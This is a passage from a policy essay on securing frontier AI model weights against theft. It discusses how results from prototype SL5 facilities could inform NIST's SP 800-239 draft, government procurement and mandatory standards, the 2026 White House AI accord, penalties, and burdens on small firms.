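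The most useful results may come from switching measures off again. For example, repairs might take three hours before step 3 and two days after it. If they drop to four hours when the team removes the outbound cap but leaves signing in place, the cap caused most of the delay, rather than signing. It delays error reports, since a 50-megabyte report takes about 17 hours to leave through it.

A quicker signing route would then be the wrong change. Raising the cap would speed up repairs, but also theft. It would be better to let engineers read the reports inside the enclave, which follows Thiergart and colleagues' advice to put systems that need a lot of data there. This would put more people close to the weights, so the red team would have to try again with one of those engineers as its insider.

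## How prototype results reach standards, contracts and law

Officials who set security rules or buy AI services need some of the same numbers as the engineers who would run such a test. A specification lists what to build, but not the price, the delivery date, how much slower people will work, or which parts a company cannot get without government help. In the United States, a route for getting this information into official standards opened in 2026, although the documents involved call for little test evidence so far.

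### Numbers that a specification cannot supply

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, but the essay gives no breakdown, and a figure that could mean $20 billion or $90 billion is hard to budget for. Building a small working site would replace part of this estimate with actual costs.

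Measuring how much secure working conditions slow researchers might also show that officials are worrying about the wrong expense. If a company employs 1,000 researchers at a total cost of $1 million each per year, and these conditions slow them by 20%, the company loses $200 million a year. By MIRI's highest estimate, the materials to shield 800 racks would be a one-time cost of about $15 million. A rule that relaxed the shielding but left slow code approvals in place would save little. Anthropic may already know how much its prototype environments slow its researchers.

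Lead times matter because rules take effect on fixed dates. If link encryptors take 14 months to arrive, no company can obey a rule that starts in 12. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US agencies. Approvals fell behind demand, and some agencies used services that FedRAMP had not approved, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report based partly on existing security rules in other industries.

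| Result from a prototype | Who could use it | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a dummy weight file escaped, and by which route | Authors of standards | The outbound cap, test method and test frequency, all of which SC-7(10) leaves blank |
| Speed lost to encryption in the chips | Buyers of chips | The largest loss that a purchase contract accepts |
| Wait for the slowest component | Regulators | The date a rule takes effect |
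| Researchers' hours lost | Companies and funding agencies | Which work has to happen inside an enclave; the size of any subsidy |
| Staff checks the company could not lawfully make | Legislators | New powers for government screening |

### Parts that only a government can supply

Staff vetting is the clearest case, and Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the US government could help with it. It could extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, but only to US citizens. It could investigate people without granting a clearance, which might work for foreign nationals but would require new legal authority. Or companies could submit names and receive a pass or fail for each. Chemical plants once screened workers this way against a terrorism database, and the program identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access. The agency that handles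 clearances already has a large backlog, so it would be useful for the people running a pilot to submit the names of their own staff and record how long the answers take.

The US government also holds some of the hardware knowledge. Nevo wants agencies to help chipmakers adopt technology that resists tampering and suppresses emissions, and notes that the government has declined to share some anti-tamper technology. Parts of its TEMPEST specifications are classified, so a company could build a shielded rack to the SL5 draft's public figure of 100 decibels without knowing whether government experts would consider it safe. In a joint prototype, a cleared team could measure the rack and report only whether it passed, which would keep the limits secret.

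Encryptors raise a similar problem. Engineers could use the same link to compare the speed and reliability of two commercial encryptors in series with those of a device certified by the National Security Agency (NSA). That would not show whether a foreign service can break the commercial pair. The NSA is better placed to judge that, and it also controls who may use the equipment it certifies for classified traffic.

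Government red teams can draw on intelligence about real attackers and run longer exercises than commercial teams. Mitch and colleagues cite an eight-month exercise by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, against another federal agency, while commercial exercises typically last two or three months. Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA that would use secret software flaws and physical break-ins. An eight-month exercise doesn't fit into a quarter, so the government would have to overlap exercises or accept less realism.

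The government may also lack enough skilled red-team staff. CISA lost some of its red team in early 2025, and military teams have trouble keeping staff. Companies may also hesitate to let government hackers into their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with exercises in which attackers and defenders cooperate openly. A prototype that runs a publicly available model would be a good place for these exercises, since it would expose few company secrets.

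### From the AI Action Plan to NIST's draft

The official US route began in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) responded with a joint draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239). NIST opened it for comment on July 27, 2026, four days after holding a workshop on the same subject.

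The workshop covered several possible standards. NIST scheduled Thiergart's talk on the SL5 overlay directly before one by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a "RAND SL3 Standard", and CAISI presented its own framework later in the session. RAND does not appear to have published its SL3 standard. The SL3 standard could be useful sooner than the SL5 one, because leading developers are reportedly already close to SL3. Auditors could probably check most of an SL3 standard with products already on the market.

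NIST's draft is more general than either. It divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and compares each with its counterpart in a supercomputing center. It recommends:

- tighter protection and monitoring of the gateway where queries arrive
- continuous logging of who uses data and models
- repeated identity checks on every user, device and program, instead of trust in anything already inside the network
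- hardware that checks software before it starts, and confidential computing
- human approval of critical actions, such as putting a new model into service

Much of what SL5 requires is outside the NIST document's scope. NIST leaves the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. The document sets no security levels. It mentions that some high-security sites can limit the rate of data passing through their gateways, but suggests no rate. The Foundation for American Innovation found two gaps in older standards, and the document covers one better than the other. It describes how attackers could exploit the controllers that administrators use to restart servers, but treats checkpoints mainly as a way to recover from breakdowns and says little about protecting them as copies of the model.

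In the draft, NIST asks for test evidence only in broad terms. Under the heading "verification-by-design", it recommends rigorous testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages of development, but it doesn't describe a test, define a failure or ask operators to submit results. NIST recognizes that an audit soon goes out of date, and it wants automated, real-time records instead. Such records would help investigators after a theft, but they would be weaker evidence that a thief could not succeed, because a skilled attacker tries to avoid creating them.

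These omissions are easier to excuse because SP 800-239 is a preliminary document. NIST intends it to inform later guidelines, just as it published a threat analysis for supercomputers before a security overlay. Comments on the draft closed on September 25, 2026. Prototype builders who want to influence specific requirements should therefore focus on the later guidelines.

Prototype results are clearly needed to fill gaps in existing standards. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 lists with five existing sets of security rules and found that several had no formal standard, including limits on a model's output and regular tests in which developers try to steal their own weights. They recommend pilot programs for outbound limits, with interim guidance until experts agree on best practice.

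### From guidance to contract

Private companies may ignore NIST's guidance, but they often have to follow it if they want to sell to the government. The law firm Wiley explains in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that SP 800-53 began as guidance, and that US procurement rules and FedRAMP now require contractors to follow it. The firm expects that SP 800-239 may also become a requirement once NIST finishes it. Wiley has a reason to stress the importance of NIST drafts, since companies pay it to help them comment on them, but the SP 800-53 precedent is real.

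A requirement as vague as "rigorous testing" becomes a bigger problem in a contract. If a prototype's developers had already tried several test methods, the people drafting the contract could copy something more precise.

In other industries, companies have failed to meet security requirements when nobody checked. Mitch and colleagues report that the US Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that contractors had not consistently put the required controls in place, and some lacked even multifactor login. The department now requires independent assessments for many contracts. Outside checks can also fail, as in the payment card industry, where researchers found that some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

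### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation.

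On December 3, 2026, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work up to a month before they know which standards to apply.

It is unclear whether the accord covers weight security, because the press summaries do not mention it, though "internal controls" could easily include rules about who may copy a model. The January standards will probably settle the question. If they leave weights out, a company could pass its audit even though a state could still steal its most valuable files. SL3 would be a more realistic minimum than SL5 if weights are included, since no auditor could confirm SL5 today. Whoever writes the standards will have almost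 no published prototype results to work from, which is a good reason to plan an early revision.

### Comparing the proposed instruments

Nevo's proposal is the most ambitious. The White House would lead a national effort over two to three years, covering hardware, software, staff, buildings and shared services such as red teams. Nevo wants SL5 to be available before the country needs it, without requiring anyone to use it immediately. The effort would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them, similar to the inference sites that RAND and others have proposed. Full-scale centers would follow, which the government would own and operate with private partners, as it does the national laboratories.

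Nevo wants the pilot sites to test components, train staff, run sensitive government workloads and serve as emergency shelters for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. Testing conflicts with sheltering dangerous models, because a test site needs visitors, frequent changes and red teams with permission to break things, and a shelter should have none of these. The government would do better to build two sites, or to finish the destructive tests before bringing in any valuable model.

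The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposes a cheaper start, in which NIST would develop a standard in phases, beginning with current best practice and working up to protection against states. Governments could then refer to the standard in procurement rules and export conditions. Export conditions could cover data centers abroad, where IAPS expects companies to build many of them because of limits on energy and permits at home. IAPS also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to hire one program manager for AI hardware security and another for physical supply chains.

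Mitch and colleagues describe two further options in detail. The first is a mandatory system, in which Congress would give an agency power to inspect developers, with the strictest rules for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The second is a procurement system, in which a developer would need approval before federal agencies could use its models.

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | Why a company would take part | Main weakness |
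|---|---|---|---|
| National sprint to SL5 | Government agencies, and companies that adopt the results | Public money and access to government technology | High cost; no duty to use what it produces |
| Government-run test site | Builders and suppliers who work there | Shared results and expert attackers | Affects other sites only if somebody acts on the results |
| Procurement conditions | Developers that sell to the government | Federal contracts | A developer can decline the business |
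| Mandatory standards | Every developer above a threshold | Fines and suspension | Heaviest burden; needs a law and skilled inspectors |

Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory standards highest for security, but the mandatory system they describe aims at roughly SL3 and SL4. Only their procurement system includes SL5, for models that handle secret and top secret data. No existing site meets SL5, so requiring it would at first exclude every supplier. The government would have to provide a suitable site or postpone the requirement until someone built one.

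Procurement also allows a developer to offer a model to agencies through an approved government cloud without protecting its own development systems to the same standard, as Mitch and colleagues point out. A thief would then take the developer's copy. A useful contract would have to cover every place where the weights exist, including the laboratory that trained them.

Setting fines also requires prototype data, because fines work best when disobeying costs more than complying. In one example, penalties for the worst violations start at $10 million and can grow by $5 million a day. A company that saved $200 million a year by avoiding secure working conditions would lose that saving after 38 days. If it actually saved $2 billion, the penalties would take more than a year to cancel the saving, and a company racing to release a model might decide to pay.

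The ratings are judgments. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to determine which existing systems produce the best security, and they interviewed few current employees of AI companies. Results from a test site would be useful whichever other instrument the government chose. Mandatory SL3 rules would not need to wait for the test site, because they would rely mostly on measures that companies can already buy.

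### Early rules and published results

Engineers know so little about SL5 systems that a binding rule could lock in a poor design. There is a precedent in chemical plant regulation, where a review cited by Mitch and colleagues found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade and that some plants considered it irrelevant. Moving faster also has risks. Mitch and colleagues warn that the quick "zero drafts" of AI standards NIST is experimenting with could fix methods in place before anyone knows which work best.

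A rule can avoid much of this by specifying a result and a test instead of a device. For example, it could limit how much of a dummy weight file a government red team can remove in 60 days, and let the company choose its own defenses. A company that found something better than a data diode could then use it without waiting for a new rule. Thiergart and colleagues also argue for standards that can change, and call their own text a first revision. But rules based on results need capable inspectors, who may disagree about whether a company's plan is good enough. A test method that had already worked in a prototype would reduce such disagreements.

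Waiting can also lock in a design, because companies are building data centers now. Adding shielding to a hall that opens in 2027 without space for it will be much harder than revising a NIST document. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it.

Publishing test results could help attackers by showing them which defenses failed. Builders can reduce this risk by publishing costs, delays and lost working hours, but sharing unrepaired flaws and network layouts only with people who need them. Mitch and colleagues suggest anonymous summaries, like a 2023 bulletin in which the NSA and CISA listed common mistakes their teams had found in large organizations. Anonymity is harder in the AI industry because it has so few leading companies that a reader might guess which one had the problem. Results from a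 government prototype would not expose any particular company.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reports on a similar dispute over the government's framework for evaluating AI models. The White House reviewed the framework with large companies but did not publish it, and critics warned that this might give some developers a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill on frontier AI oversight, argued that the subject belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". If only the largest companies saw the results of a security prototype, smaller ones would have the same complaint, and outside engineers could not check the work.

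### Small firms and the pace of development

Strict security is easier for rich companies to afford. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms, especially start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the rules for defense contractors a serious barrier, and that some avoid defense work altogether. A firm that small could not afford an SL5 site costing billions of dollars.

The usual way to limit the burden on small firms is to make the rules depend on the risk. In the mandatory system that Mitch and colleagues outline, developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ calculations would register them, meet basic standards and certify their own compliance. This helps small firms with modest models, but not a small firm that trains a very capable one. Such a firm could rent space in a shared government center instead of building its own. A center holding several companies' best models would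 be an especially attractive target, so each company would need its own enclave and keys. Free government red-team exercises, which the US already offers to defense contractors, would also help.

The last objection is that good security might encourage recklessness. A government that expects a rival to steal any model it builds has less to gain from racing ahead. If it believed its weights were safe, it might push companies to develop dangerous models faster. Nevo writes, as reassurance, that creating the tools for SL5 does not by itself slow AI progress, but someone who wants development to slow down could see that as the problem.

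There is little evidence about how large this effect would be. Companies have continued to build stronger models while their protection remained around SL3, so poor security has not visibly held them back. Theft could also speed up a race, because a rival with a stolen copy would be close behind and the leader would find it harder to pause. Better security would give the leader more time but would not oblige it to spend that time on safety. Legislators could address this by assessing security and control separately. Passing an SL5 test would be evidence that a model is hard to steal, but a developer seeking permission to train a more powerful one would still have to show that it could control the new model.
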